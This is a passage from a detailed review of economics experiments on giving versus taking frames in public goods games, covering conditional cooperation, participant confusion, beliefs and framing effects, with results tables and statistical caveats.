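| Giving, individual choices visible | 3.8 | 2.7 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) | 2.2 (not significant) |
| Taking, only the total visible | 9.5 | 2.2 (not significant) | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) |
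| Taking, individual choices visible | 8.9 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

If 5 per cent of people contributed nothing in the giving game, an odds ratio of 9.5 would imply that about 33 per cent would do so in the taking game. In fixed groups, taking led to much more free riding whether or not people could see individual choices. Full cooperation rose clearly only when people were taking and could also see what the others did. In fixed groups with both features, more than half of all decisions were either full free riding or full cooperation.

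Cox and Stoddard suggest that people who share a pool may form a norm of taking nothing. Taking even a little then breaks the norm, so anyone who is going to break it may as well take everything. When people are giving, a moderate contribution still looks like a contribution. This would explain why visibility matters, since a member who sees that one person took a lot knows that somebody broke the norm, while a group total could hide this. Cox and Stoddard did not measure norms, and they present their account as a conjecture. Molenmaker, Lelieveld and colleagues interpret differences between the two dilemmas through a "logic of appropriateness", in which people ask what someone like them should do in that situation.

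Two details make the size of their effects uncertain. After extreme choices seemed common in the first two sessions of the condition with taking, fixed groups and visible choices, they spent their remaining money on a third. The pattern appeared again, but the pooled results include the two sessions that prompted the third. That condition also had 32 men and only 13 women, and men were more likely than women to contribute nothing and more likely to contribute everything. The odds ratios adjust for gender, but such an uneven sample makes the adjustment less reliable.

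Gender may also explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Cox and Stoddard found that taking slightly lowered cooperation among men and slightly raised it among women. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the difference between them was significant in their fullest analysis. Cox had also found a stronger effect for men. So even with the same game, an experiment with mostly male participants could find less cooperation under taking, while one with mostly female participants could find no such effect.

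In Cartwright and Ramalingam's experiment, choices again became more extreme under taking. Free riding roughly doubled, but with benefit wording the share of group members who contributed everything also rose, from 15 per cent under giving to 27 per cent under taking. With harm wording, the share was 22 per cent under giving and 19 per cent under taking, which is not a significant difference. More full cooperation therefore offset some of the extra free riding only when the instructions described the benefits of leaving tokens in the pool.

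Groups that could take left an average of 29.0 of the 80 tokens in the pool under benefit wording and 27.9 under harm wording. The averages for giving were higher, at 31.3 and 38.5, but neither difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Cartwright's explanation for the mixed results

Cartwright argued in 2016 that the results disagree because many experimenters changed the externality wording when they moved the tokens. If harm wording lowers contributions, people will contribute less in a taking game that uses it, even if taking itself makes no difference. When he plotted the contributions in Khadjavi and Lange's experiment and in Cox's, the gaps closely resembled those Andreoni and Park had found by changing only the wording. Messer and colleagues used benefit wording in both games, and the gap disappeared. Robin Cubitt and colleagues, who also used benefit wording in both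 games but had people play only once, found no difference in average contributions either.

If his argument is right, average cooperation should be lower in a taking game that stresses harm than in a giving game that stresses benefit. If the taking game also stresses benefit, average cooperation should be the same in both.

| Experiment | Wording in the taking game | Predicted effect of taking | Average cooperation under taking |
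|---|---|---|---|
| Khadjavi and Lange | Harm | Lower | Lower |
| Cox | Harm | Lower | Lower |
| Cox and Stoddard | Harm | Lower | Not lower overall, and higher in the first round |
| Cartwright and Ramalingam | Harm | Lower | No significant difference |
| Messer and colleagues | Benefit | No difference | Little difference |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Benefit | No difference | No significant difference |
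| Cartwright and Ramalingam | Benefit | No difference | No significant difference |

The prediction fits all three comparisons with benefit wording but only two of the four with harm wording. The support from the benefit comparisons is weaker than it appears, because small experiments often miss real differences. Cartwright acknowledged that Cox and Stoddard's results showed a need to better understand the effect of wording, but he did not explain them.

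Most of these experiments also came out before Cartwright proposed his explanation, so they can't serve as independent tests of it. His later experiment with Ramalingam can, because it varied the wording and the starting point separately. The explanation depends on harm wording lowering contributions, but it did not do so in either game, so there was no wording effect that could have been mistaken for an effect of taking. Cartwright and Ramalingam acknowledge that this is inconsistent with his earlier paper.

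The results of the Maintenance game are also hard to reconcile with his explanation. Contributions are lower in Maintenance than in Provision, but if the mixed wording in Maintenance is closer to benefit than to harm, his explanation predicts little or no difference.

His warning against changing several things at once still holds, but his explanation for the mixed results is at best incomplete. Different kinds of participants and the greater spread of choices in the taking frame probably contribute too.

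### Adding up the experiments

Cox and Stoddard listed 17 earlier comparisons in linear games. Seven found no difference in average cooperation, eight found more under giving and two found more under taking. Three of the eight, by Andreoni, by Park, and by Fujimoto and Park, changed only the wording, not where the tokens started. Excluding those three leaves 14 comparisons, five of which found more cooperation under giving. One of these five is a later version of the experiment by Brandts and Schwieren, whose 2004 draft found no significant difference in the overall average.

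A count like this suggests that taking is more likely to lower cooperation than to raise it, but it gives an experiment with a few dozen people as much weight as one with several hundred. It also treats "no significant difference" as "no difference". A meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes, can avoid both problems. Brandts and Schwieren cite two from 1998, by Levin and colleagues and by Kühberger, which found that describing a dilemma as a public good or a public bad had less effect than the best-known framing problem in psychology, where people choose between responses to a disease described by lives saved or lives lost. Both meta-analyses predate most of the economic experiments on taking, so they provide little evidence about how large an effect, in tokens, the starting allocation has.

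More extreme choices also make averages less reliable. Suppose everyone contributes 10 of 20 tokens in one condition, while in another each person is equally likely to contribute 0 or 20. The expected average is 10 in both. Every group of four in the first condition will average exactly 10, but only three groups in eight will in the second, and one in eight will average either 0 or 20. If taking makes people choose the extremes, experimenters need more groups to measure its effect on the average, and the results of small experiments will differ by chance more often.

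In Cartwright and Ramalingam's experiment, which had 47 groups, the pool held about 6.5 fewer tokens out of 80 under taking than under giving, averaged over the two wordings. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 2 tokens more under taking to about 15 fewer. The result is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a drop of more than a third from the giving average of 35. Cartwright and Ramalingam give some support to the view of Gächter and colleagues that taking lowers contributions and that random variation sometimes hides this, but they think any such effect is small.

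## Conditional cooperation measured directly

Group averages are noisy, and even a precise average would not show why people cooperate less in Maintenance. Fewer of them may be willing to match others' cooperation, or they may be just as willing but expect less of one another. Either could lower the average, since a conditional cooperator who expects nothing of others makes the same choice as a free rider. In 2017, Gächter and colleagues paid participants in a one-shot game to guess what the rest of their group would do. On average, those in Provision expected the others to contribute 9.6 tokens each, while those in Maintenance expected them to leave 7.8. To test whether willingness to match also differed, the researchers used the strategy method, whose table holds these expectations fixed.

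### What an answer in the table costs

The participants were students at the University of Nottingham, and each played only one of the two games. After they filled in their tables, one person in the room drew a coloured ball from an urn to select the member of each group whose table would count. In an example from the instructions, the other three members contribute 0, 2 and 4 tokens, an average of 2. If the selected member wrote 1 in the row for 2, the pool holds 7 tokens and pays each member 2.8. She also keeps 19 tokens, so she earns 21.8. If she wrote 19, the pool holds 25 tokens and pays each member 10. She keeps 1 token, so she earns 11. In the Maintenance version, the other three withdraw 20, 18 and 16 tokens and the selected member withdraws either 19 or 1, with the same payoffs.

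The draw gives people only a weak reason to fill in the table honestly. A participant's table has a one in four chance of counting, and even then only one of its 21 rows matters. Writing 20 in the row where the others contribute everything costs 12 points, or £2.40, if that row applies. If all the rows were equally likely to apply, the average cost would be about 3 pence. It is therefore cheap to look cooperative in the table, but equally so in both games.

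The classification rule does not depend on how steeply the entries in a table rise. Someone who matches the others' average contribution in every row is a conditional cooperator, and so is someone who contributes one token for every four that the others contribute on average. When the others contribute everything, the first person gives up 12 points and the second only 3. One game could therefore have fewer conditional cooperators than another, or weaker ones, or both.

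### Fewer people match others in Maintenance

All 704 students in the three main experiments of 2017 first filled in a table. Conditional cooperators made up 64 per cent of students in Provision and 42 per cent in Maintenance. Another 172 students, who then played a game with punishment, showed a similar gap.

In 2022, Gächter and colleagues repeated the test with 703 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. These participants were older on average than the students and played for much less money.

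| Sample | Conditional cooperators, Provision | Conditional cooperators, Maintenance | Free riders, Provision | Free riders, Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 704 students | 64% | 42% | 17% | 28% |
| 172 students | 57% | 33% | 18% | 35% |
| 703 online workers | 80% | 67% | 8% | 17% |

The online workers were more cooperative than the students in both games, but the frame had an effect in the same direction. The gap in conditional cooperators was smaller online, at 13 percentage points, but not significantly smaller. With samples of this size, each of the two larger estimates has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. Gächter and colleagues calculated that 215 online workers would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one among the students, but they planned for 700 because they did not know how a more varied group would behave.

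The gap doesn't depend on the classification rule. In the supplement to the 2017 article, the researchers used a statistical procedure to group similar tables without defining the types in advance. Two of the six resulting groups were conditional cooperators. When the others contributed 20 tokens, the strong ones contributed an average of 18.3 and the weak ones 12.7. Strong conditional cooperators made up 39 per cent of participants in Provision and 32 per cent in Maintenance, a difference that is only just significant. For weak ones, the shares were 20 and 7 per cent. Most of the gap therefore comes from people who match others only part of the way.

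Maintenance also had more people whose contributions depended little on what the others contributed, and not all of them were selfish. The procedure classified 13 per cent of participants in Maintenance and 7 per cent in Provision as "midrange". This group contributed about 15 tokens when the others contributed nothing and about 10 when the others contributed everything. People who contributed nearly everything whatever the others did were also slightly more common in Maintenance (5 per cent against 2 per cent), although this difference could be due to chance.

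These people affect the average table. The researchers fitted a straight line to all the tables in each game, with x as the average effective contribution of the other three:

Provision: own contribution = 1.3 + 0.51x

Maintenance: own contribution = 3.1 + 0.33x

The flatter slope in Maintenance means that people respond less to what others contribute. The average person contributes more in Maintenance than in Provision when the others contribute nothing, but less when they contribute everything (9.7 tokens against 11.4). The two lines cross when the others contribute about 10 tokens.

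Having fewer conditional cooperators therefore doesn't necessarily make a group cooperate less. When others cooperate at the levels people usually expected, between about 7 and 10 tokens, cooperation is similar in both treatments and slightly higher in Maintenance for most of that range. When others cooperate a lot, cooperation is lower in Maintenance because fewer people respond by cooperating too.

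### From tables to actual choices

After filling in the table, 288 of the students made one ordinary decision in a new group. The pool ended with an average of 32.6 out of 80 tokens in Provision and 23.8 in Maintenance, which is 27 per cent lower. It ended with fewer than 8 tokens in 23 per cent of Maintenance groups and in no Provision groups. Among the online workers, the average contribution was 52 per cent of the maximum in Provision and 39 per cent in Maintenance.

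The researchers could use each student's table to predict this decision. If a student expected the others to contribute 8 tokens on average and had written 6 in that row, the prediction was 6. For 62 per cent of the students in Provision and 63 per cent in Maintenance, the actual decision was within 2 tokens of the prediction. This makes it more likely that the tables reflect how people approach the game. Some of the predictions were easy, though, because the prediction for a free rider is zero whatever she expects.

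In both games, students overestimated how much the others would cooperate. Students in Maintenance expected the others to leave 7.8 tokens each, but the average was about 6. Students in Provision expected the others to contribute 9.6 tokens each, but the average was about 8. A conditional cooperator who expects too much will be disappointed if the game continues.

### What happens when people play again

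The other 416 students played for 27 rounds, without knowing in advance how many there would be. After each round, they learned the total in the pool. The groups changed at random every round for 256 of them and stayed the same for the other 160.

| Average tokens in the pool (out of 80) | Maintenance, changing groups | Provision, changing groups | Maintenance, fixed groups | Provision, fixed groups |
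|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 22.7 | 29.5 | 27.7 | 41.3 |
| Rounds 1–9 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 23.7 |
| Rounds 10–18 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| Rounds 19–27 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| All rounds | 7.0 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 16.9 |

With changing groups, cooperation was initially higher in Provision, although the difference in the first round just missed significance at the 5 per cent level. By the middle rounds, cooperation had almost disappeared in both games, and so had the difference between them. The average over all 27 rounds alone would therefore suggest that the frame hardly mattered.

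With fixed groups, the pool remained smaller in Maintenance than in Provision, by 37 per cent over all rounds. Gächter and colleagues describe the difference as persistent. The evidence is strongest for the early rounds. The difference was also large in the later rounds, but there were only 20 groups in each game and they varied a great deal, so it was not significant in either the middle or the last nine rounds taken alone.

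In a fixed group, even a selfish person has a reason to cooperate, because her restraint now may encourage the others to show restraint later. The researchers call this weak reciprocity, as opposed to strong reciprocity, where someone matches others even though she will never meet them again. In Provision, the pool was twice as large in fixed groups as in changing ones, but in Maintenance it was only 3.6 tokens larger, a difference that could be due to chance. The prospect of meeting again therefore increased cooperation much more in groups that had to give than in groups that had to refrain from taking.

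The researchers also estimated how strongly people reacted to one another during play, by calculating how much a person's effective contribution rose for each extra token the other three had contributed, on average, in the previous round. A value of 0.43 means that a person contributed 4.3 tokens more when the others' average contribution in the previous round had been 10 tokens higher.

| Response to last round's average | Maintenance, changing groups | Provision, changing groups | Maintenance, fixed groups | Provision, fixed groups |
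|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Conditional cooperators | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Free riders | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Others | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Overall, people responded less in Maintenance than in Provision, and the labels from the tables predicted who would respond most in nearly every case. With changing groups, even people labeled conditional cooperators responded only half as strongly in Maintenance as in Provision. But free riders in Provision responded to strangers in changing groups, although according to their tables they should have contributed nothing.

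These estimates are weaker evidence than the tables because they can't separate two reasons a person may contribute more after a good round. She may want to repay the others, or she may now expect more from them in the next round. When the researchers related contributions to people's stated expectations instead, the response was still significantly weaker in Maintenance with changing groups, but the difference in fixed groups was no longer significant. They were also wary of that test, since people may adjust their stated expectations to justify what they already plan to do.

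### A toy example of the decline

A simple calculation shows how a difference in types can turn into a difference in cooperation. Suppose conditional cooperators contribute exactly what the average person contributed in the last round, and everyone else contributes nothing. Then

next round's average = share of conditional cooperators × last round's average

If both games start at an average contribution of 10 tokens, the average falls to 6.4, then 4.1, then 2.6 with 64 per cent conditional cooperators. With 42 per cent, it falls to 4.2, then 1.8, then 0.7. The first population has only one and a half times as many conditional cooperators as the second, but after three rounds it contributes three and a half times as much, because the average is multiplied by the share of conditional cooperators in every round. Contributions in both populations end up near zero, so the gap eventually closes,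 as it did in the changing groups.

The example exaggerates how fast cooperation falls. If each game starts from its actual first-round average in the changing groups, the formula predicts an average pool of about 9 tokens in Provision and 4 in Maintenance over the first nine rounds. The actual figures were 15.6 and 10.4. One reason is that the formula assumes everyone except the conditional cooperators contributes nothing, but many of the "others" contribute quite a lot. This makes the prediction less accurate for Maintenance, where the "others" made up 30 per cent of participants, compared with 19 per cent in Provision. But real conditional cooperators often match contributions only partly, which on its own would make cooperation fall faster than in the example.

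The formula also treats the whole population as one big group, whereas in fixed groups of four, chance affects who ends up together. If groups form at random, all four members will be conditional cooperators in 17 per cent of groups when conditional cooperators make up 64 per cent of the population, but in only 3 per cent when they make up 42 per cent. Four people who match one another exactly can keep cooperating indefinitely. A few such groups could keep the average up in Provision long after most groups have stopped cooperating, which may be part of the reason the gap lasted longer when groups stayed together.

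The example also leaves out the motive of cooperating now to encourage cooperation later. It starts both games at the same level of cooperation, whereas actual groups began with more cooperation in Provision.

### Simulated experiments

Gächter and colleagues used a simulation to explain why, if Maintenance lowers cooperation, so many experiments have found no difference or the opposite. They paired a random table from one Maintenance player with a random expectation from another, then looked up the choice the table listed for that expectation. They did this 60 times for Maintenance and 60 times for Provision, because earlier experiments typically had 60 people per game. Together, these draws made up one simulated experiment, and they ran 1,000.

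Average cooperation was lower in Maintenance in 70 per cent of the experiments. It was 9 per cent lower on average, and the middle half of the experiments ranged from 24 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. With 100 people per game, the average hardly changed, but the results varied less.

An experimenter with 60 people per game should therefore expect to find more cooperation in Maintenance about three times in ten, even if the frame affects everyone exactly as the Nottingham data suggest. This partly explains the mixed record. But Maintenance would have the lower average about half the time if the frame had no effect, so 70 per cent is a modest tendency. That figure also includes differences of any size, many of which would be too small to be significant. The simulation reuses the same students' answers, so it isn't independent evidence that the effect exists.

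The simulated drop of 9 per cent is also much smaller than the 27 per cent drop in the actual one-shot game. One likely reason is that the simulation pairs each table with someone else's expectation. If conditional cooperators tend to expect more cooperation than free riders, random pairing removes that link, so having more conditional cooperators raises cooperation less.

The simulated drop in cooperation in Maintenance is probably mostly due to people expecting less of one another. As a rough check, entering the average expectation for each game into the two straight lines above gives about 5.5 tokens in Maintenance and 5.9 in Provision, which is close to the simulated ratio. Entering the same expectation for both games removes the drop or slightly reverses it. Maintenance affects willingness to match mainly when others cooperate a lot.

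### Do people keep their type?

To test whether the types were stable, Gächter and colleagues invited some of the students back after four months, without having warned them, and 119 completed the same task again. The overall shares of the types hardly changed, and the difference between the games remained.

Individuals were less consistent. In Provision, 66 per cent had the same type both times, and in Maintenance 59 per cent did. If people had drawn a type at random each time in the observed proportions, 46 per cent would have matched in Provision and 35 per cent in Maintenance. In both games, consistency was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. Conditional cooperation is therefore a real tendency that can change within a person, and the shares of types in a population are more reliable than any one person's label.

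Another 116 students filled in the table and came back five months later to play the ordinary game once. The researchers again predicted the students' choices from their tables and their new expectations. The most common error and the median error were both zero, and the predictions worked equally well in both games.

People's types also depend on the payoffs. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, had people play eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which one player moved after seeing what the other had done. Few of the second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight. More of them returned cooperation when they had less to gain by defecting, and when defecting would cost the other player more. Provision and Maintenance have the same payoffs, so payoffs can't explain the difference between them.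 But the figures of 64 and 42 per cent come from a game in which cooperating costs 0.6 per token, and they could be quite different if that cost were different.

*Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021) compared the strategy method with ordinary simultaneous choices in a prisoner's dilemma. People were more selfish under the strategy method than their expectations and ordinary choices would imply, entirely because conditional cooperators who expected little of others cooperated less. The method also changed which norm people had in mind, from giving half to matching what others do. A table that lists every possible average of others' choices may therefore encourage the matching it is supposed to measure. The comparison between the two games is still fair if this effect is equal in both, but the table could enlarge the gap if people find it more natural to match gifts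 than to match restraint.

### Two larger experiments

By contrast, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2013) found that preferences were stable. In *Understanding the Nature of Cooperation Variability*, they measured people's preferences and expectations in a large public goods experiment and used them to model how the frame affected choices. The frame had only a small effect on average cooperation but a substantial one on how much people differed from one another. They attributed this almost entirely to expectations, which varied more in one frame than in the other.

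The small effect on the average fits the two lines that cross near the middle, and the greater variety fits the extreme choices Cox and Stoddard found when people took from a pool. The stable preferences do not fit the Nottingham results. However, Gächter and colleagues cite a later article by the same Danish team, and a leadership experiment by Frackenpohl, Hillenbrand and Kube, as finding fewer conditional cooperators in the taking frame. On balance, the evidence therefore favours a difference in the tables, although the 2013 result is a reason not to attribute all of the difference in behaviour to the tables.

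The largest comparison is in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, where 3,653 people each played one of the two games once, with 10 tokens each. Those without a time limit contributed 6.6 tokens in Provision and effectively contributed 6.1 in Maintenance. This gap of about 5 percentage points is only just significant, and less than half as large as the gaps among the students and the online workers. Among people who had to decide either quickly or slowly, the gap was 7 points in the first study and 4 points in the second.

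Outright free riding differed more clearly between the games. Across the timed conditions of both studies, 1 to 5 per cent of people contributed nothing in Provision, while 8 to 11 per cent withdrew everything in Maintenance. Isler and colleagues also report that expectations and preferences for conditional cooperation differed between the games, and that together they predicted how much people cooperated.

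The time limits tested whether people are selfish or cooperative by instinct. On one view, people cooperate out of habit until they think about it and realize that it doesn't pay. On another, they feel an impulse to take what they can and need time to resist it. In the first study, it made no difference whether people had to answer within 10 seconds or wait at least that long. In the second, the researchers cut the limit for quick answers to 5 seconds. The gap between the games was 7 points among people under time pressure and 1 point among those who had to wait, because hurried people took more from the pool in Maintenance.

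This suggests that some of the gap is a first reaction that people correct when they have time. But the effect was small and barely significant, and the first study had not found it. The same pattern appeared when people were grouped by how long they chose to take. Cooperation was 13.5 points higher in Provision among those who answered within 5 seconds, but did not differ significantly among those who took more than 10 seconds. People who decide quickly may differ in other ways from those who decide slowly, so this comparison can't show that time itself closed the gap.

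Participants in the first study also guessed how socially appropriate others would consider different choices, and earned money for accurate guesses. They rated contributing nothing in Provision as less appropriate than withdrawing everything in Maintenance, although the two choices have the same effect on everyone's earnings. People who thought free riding was more acceptable tended to cooperate less.

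Participants' understanding also differed between the games. They answered two paid questions about which choice would earn them the most individually and which would earn the group the most. In Maintenance, 62 per cent correctly identified the selfish choice, compared with 44 per cent in Provision, while 60 per cent in Maintenance and 75 per cent in Provision identified the best choice for the group. People who knew the selfish choice cooperated a little less than those who didn't, and people who knew the best choice for the group cooperated considerably more.

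In the second study, the difference between the games remained significant when Isler and colleagues adjusted for whether people had answered both questions correctly. When they adjusted for each answer separately, the difference disappeared. They had not planned this second analysis, and it can't establish the direction of cause and effect. Misunderstanding may have changed people's choices. Alternatively, the frame may have drawn their attention to their own gain in one game and the group's in the other, changing both their answers and their choices.

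## Confusion, beliefs or preferences

There are three main explanations for why fewer people match others' cooperation in Maintenance than in Provision. Some of the people who match others in Provision may be confused and think that matching earns them the most money. The frame may change what people expect of one another. Or people may care less about returning cooperation when it takes the form of restraint. Clearer instructions could fix confusion, and telling people what others are doing could raise low expectations, but neither would help much if the difference comes from what people want.

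### Thinking that matching pays

Suppose someone wrongly believes that she earns the most by contributing 20 tokens when the others all contribute 20. She would earn 32 by doing so, but 44 by contributing nothing. The entries in her table rise with the others' contributions, so an experimenter classifies her as a conditional cooperator, although she is only trying to make money. If this mistake is more common in Provision, that game will seem to have more conditional cooperators even if people want the same things in both games.

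Timothy Cason and Charles Plott showed in 2014 that mistakes can look like preferences. They studied odd bids under a pricing rule that economists use to measure how much someone values an item. Some participants had mistaken the rule for that of an auction in which the winner pays his bid, and their odd bids made it seem that people's preferences depended on how the experimenter described the task.

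Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017), in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, tested this explanation for giving and taking with 2,042 people representative of the Danish population. Participants filled in their tables and later answered questions about what a person with a particular goal should do. In the giving game 51 per cent made some mistake, compared with 41 per cent in the taking game. The frame had a significant effect on cooperation preferences in the full sample, but not among participants who made no mistakes. Their 2011 draft, *Framing and Misperceptions in a Public Good Experiment*, had claimed that the effect disappears. The published wording is more careful, since an effect can exist but be too small or too uncertain to be significant.

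Gächter and colleagues ran a similar test with 696 Nottingham students, but asked the questions before the students filled in their tables. Everyone first had to answer ten practice questions correctly. They then answered eight more, worth 10 pence each, and did not learn how they had done until the end. Four were payoff questions, about what they and the others would earn if they cooperated alone or free rode alone. The other four were goal questions, about how much someone should contribute to earn the most for himself, or for the group, if the others contributed an average of 0 or 20 tokens.

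The students got 92 per cent of the answers right in Maintenance and 89 per cent in Provision. The difference was largest for the question of what a selfish person should do when the others contribute 20, which 94 per cent answered correctly in Maintenance and 86 per cent in Provision. Five per cent of students in Maintenance and 13 per cent in Provision thought that a selfish person should contribute more when the others contribute 20 than when they contribute nothing. The researchers call this mistaken conditional cooperation.

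In Provision, 20 per cent of the conditional cooperators made this mistake, compared with only 3 per cent of the free riders. In Maintenance, only 3 per cent of the conditional cooperators made it, and it was most common among people who were neither conditional cooperators nor free riders. Confusion therefore probably inflates the number of conditional cooperators in Provision but hardly affects it in Maintenance.

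| Students included | Conditional cooperators, Provision | Conditional cooperators, Maintenance | Free riders, Provision | Free riders, Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 696 | 51% | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| 572 with no mistake in the payoff questions | 49% | 34% | 29% | 41% |
| 632 without mistaken conditional cooperation | 46% | 34% | 31% | 41% |
| 463 with no mistake in the goal questions | 45% | 35% | 32% | 43% |

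Removing the students who made mistakes narrows the gap in the share of conditional cooperators from 17 percentage points to between 10 and 15, depending on the type of mistake. Almost all of the narrowing comes from Provision. The gap in the share of free riders hardly changes.

The 10-point gap in the last row is only just significant, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 19 points. When Gächter and colleagues divided the students in this row into six types instead of three, the overall distribution no longer differed significantly between the games. Including several rare types in the comparison makes it harder to detect a difference in a common one, so this doesn't overturn the result, but it shows how little evidence remains after the strictest filter.

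In the Nottingham experiment, 80 per cent of the conditional cooperators in Provision and 97 per cent in Maintenance did not think that matching paid, so most of them apparently knew that they were giving up money. This is firmer evidence against a broader claim. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues argued in 2016, after having people play with computers, that conditional cooperation is largely confusion.

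### Why the Danish and British results differ

In both experiments, people made more mistakes when giving than when taking, and excluding those who made mistakes weakened the effect of the frame. A significant difference between the frames remained in only one.

One possible reason is that the questions came after the choices. A Dane who had just matched the others in row after row might have answered the questions the same way, out of habit or to justify what he had done. Removing him would then remove someone who really wanted to match. Since there are more such people in the giving game, this would shrink the gap even if confusion caused none of it.

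Asking first avoids this problem but may change how people play. The Nottingham students who answered the extra questions were more selfish than the earlier students who had not, with about 10 percentage points more free riders in each game. Gächter and colleagues suggest that the questions either corrected mistakes or made people think more about money. The shift was similar in both games, so it probably didn't cause the difference between them.

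The samples differ too. Mistakes were less common among the students, of whom 37 per cent in Provision and 29 per cent in Maintenance got at least one goal question wrong. A national sample also includes people who may react to the frame differently from students. Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017), in *Cooperation, Framing and Political Attitudes*, found that people's politics made no difference to how much they gave to a public good. When people took from one, those on the left cooperated significantly more than those in the centre or on the right, so the size of the frame effect can depend on who takes part.

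The loss of participants probably doesn't explain the Danish result. If half of the 2,042 Danes played each game, about 1,100 remained after the removals, more than twice as many as in the strictest Nottingham comparison. With that many people, a 10-point gap would probably have been significant. The gap was therefore probably smaller among Danes who understood the game than among the students, though it may not have been zero. A significant result in one experiment and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the two effects differ.

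### What removing people can show

If the gap remains after the researchers remove everyone who fails a test, those people can't be its only source. But the change in the gap doesn't measure how much of it confusion caused, because the frame affects who fails. Some students who passed in Maintenance would have failed in Provision, so the remaining students in the two games are no longer comparable, despite random assignment.

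A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In Nottingham, 71 per cent passed all the goal questions in Maintenance and 63 per cent did so in Provision. If anyone who would pass in Provision would also pass in Maintenance, then 63 per cent of students would pass whichever game they played, and another 8 per cent would pass only in Maintenance. Among the 63 per cent, the share of conditional cooperators in Maintenance is 39 per cent if none of the 8 per cent are conditional cooperators in that game, and 27 per cent if all of them are. The share in Provision is 45 per cent, so the gap among students who would understand both games is between about 6 and 18 points, before allowing for sampling error. This supports the view that something besides confusion is involved, but leaves the size of its effect very uncertain.

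The tests also measure confusion imperfectly. The most difficult goal question was how much to contribute for the group's sake when the others contribute nothing. The answer is 20, but more than a fifth of the students in each game got it wrong, perhaps because it seems pointless to contribute alone. Someone can make this mistake and still know what it would cost her to match others' contributions. The strictest filter therefore removes some people whose mistakes have little to do with conditional cooperation.

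Experimenters could avoid much of this by thoroughly training a random half of the participants in each game in the payoffs, and keeping everyone in the analysis. If the gap were smaller among trained participants, confusion would be the likely reason, provided the training did not also make people more selfish in one game than in the other.

### Expectations about expectations

A person's first-order beliefs are about what the others will do, and her second-order beliefs are about what they expect her to do. The strategy method fixes the first-order beliefs but not the second-order ones. Someone filling in the row where the others contribute everything can still wonder whether they expect her to do the same.

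Second-order beliefs can matter even when other people's behaviour is certain. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, imagine someone dividing $1,000 with a person who has to accept whatever he offers. If the experimenter calls this "the let's-split-a-grand game", the divider may think the other person expects half. If it is called "the German tipping game", he may think she expects small change. Someone who hates to disappoint others would then give more under the first name.

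Dufwenberg and colleagues tested whether giving and taking frames change beliefs by having 255 people in Bonn play a linear game once, in groups of three. Each token in the pool paid half a token to each member. After choosing, participants guessed what the other two had contributed and what those two had guessed. They earned €20 for each guess that was exactly right.

| Average tokens out of 20 | Giving | Taking |
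|---|---|---|
| What participants expected others to contribute | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| What they thought others expected | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| What they contributed | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The frame clearly affected both kinds of belief. The difference in contributions was about half as large and just missed significance at the 5 per cent level. This fits the results from Nottingham, where people also expected less of one another in Maintenance, and lower expectations may have led people to contribute less.

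But participants stated their beliefs after choosing what to do. Someone who had just taken everything might have said he expected little of the others so that he would feel better about it, or might have assumed they were like him. In either case, his choice would have shaped his stated beliefs. Asking first could have avoided this, but the researchers did not want the guessing task to influence people's choices.

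A second part of the experiment varied the name of the game, calling it "the experiment" for some participants and "the community experiment" for others. The community label lowered average contributions from 5.2 to 3.5 tokens, and beliefs fell too, although one might expect the label to encourage cooperation.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2023) also varied only the name. In Zurich, 188 people each played the Provision game under one of four names: the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or just the Game. Each person filled in a table, made a single decision, and then played ten rounds in changing groups. The name had no significant effect on the single decision or on the distribution of types.

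Over the ten rounds, people contributed an average of 11.2 tokens in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. They expected others to contribute 11.9 tokens in the Community Game and 9.0 in the Wall Street Game. These expectations had been almost identical in the first round, so the label did not immediately change what people thought of one another. The difference between the two versions grew as people played, and in every version expectations were the best predictor of contributions.

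These results support the beliefs explanation less strongly than they may seem to. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 60 per cent in the Wall Street Game to 77 per cent in the Environment Game. This difference is as large as the one between Provision and Maintenance in the Nottingham test, but with 48 people per label it could easily be due to chance, so the experiment was too small to rule out an effect on preferences. The difference in contributions is also less certain than it would be if participants had acted independently, because each label had only two sessions and everyone in a session could affect everyone else over ten rounds.

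A 2012 experiment by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues, which Bernold and colleagues describe, is a better test of how labels work. When both players chose at once, people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the Community Game than in one called the Stock Market Game. When they took turns, the label made no difference. Someone who already knows what the other player did has no need to guess, so the label probably worked by changing what players expected each other to do.

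Changing from giving to taking appears to do more than changing a label does, since behavior still differs between the two frames when people are shown a table of what the others have done. Beliefs about what others will do (first-order beliefs) therefore can't explain the difference, though beliefs about what others expect (second-order beliefs) still could.

### How people judge giving and restraint

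People may respond differently to the same contribution because they see it differently. To test this, Gächter and colleagues described one of the two games to 185 students and 401 online workers, none of whom had played it. Each person rated the kindness of three group members who effectively contributed an average of 0, 10 or 20 tokens, on a scale from −100 (very unkind) to +100 (very kind). In a separate survey, 347 students and 402 online workers rated from 0 to 100 how guilty they would feel about free riding in each case. The figures below come from straight lines fitted to the ratings.

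| | Others contribute 0, Provision | Others contribute 0, Maintenance | Others contribute 20, Provision | Others contribute 20, Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
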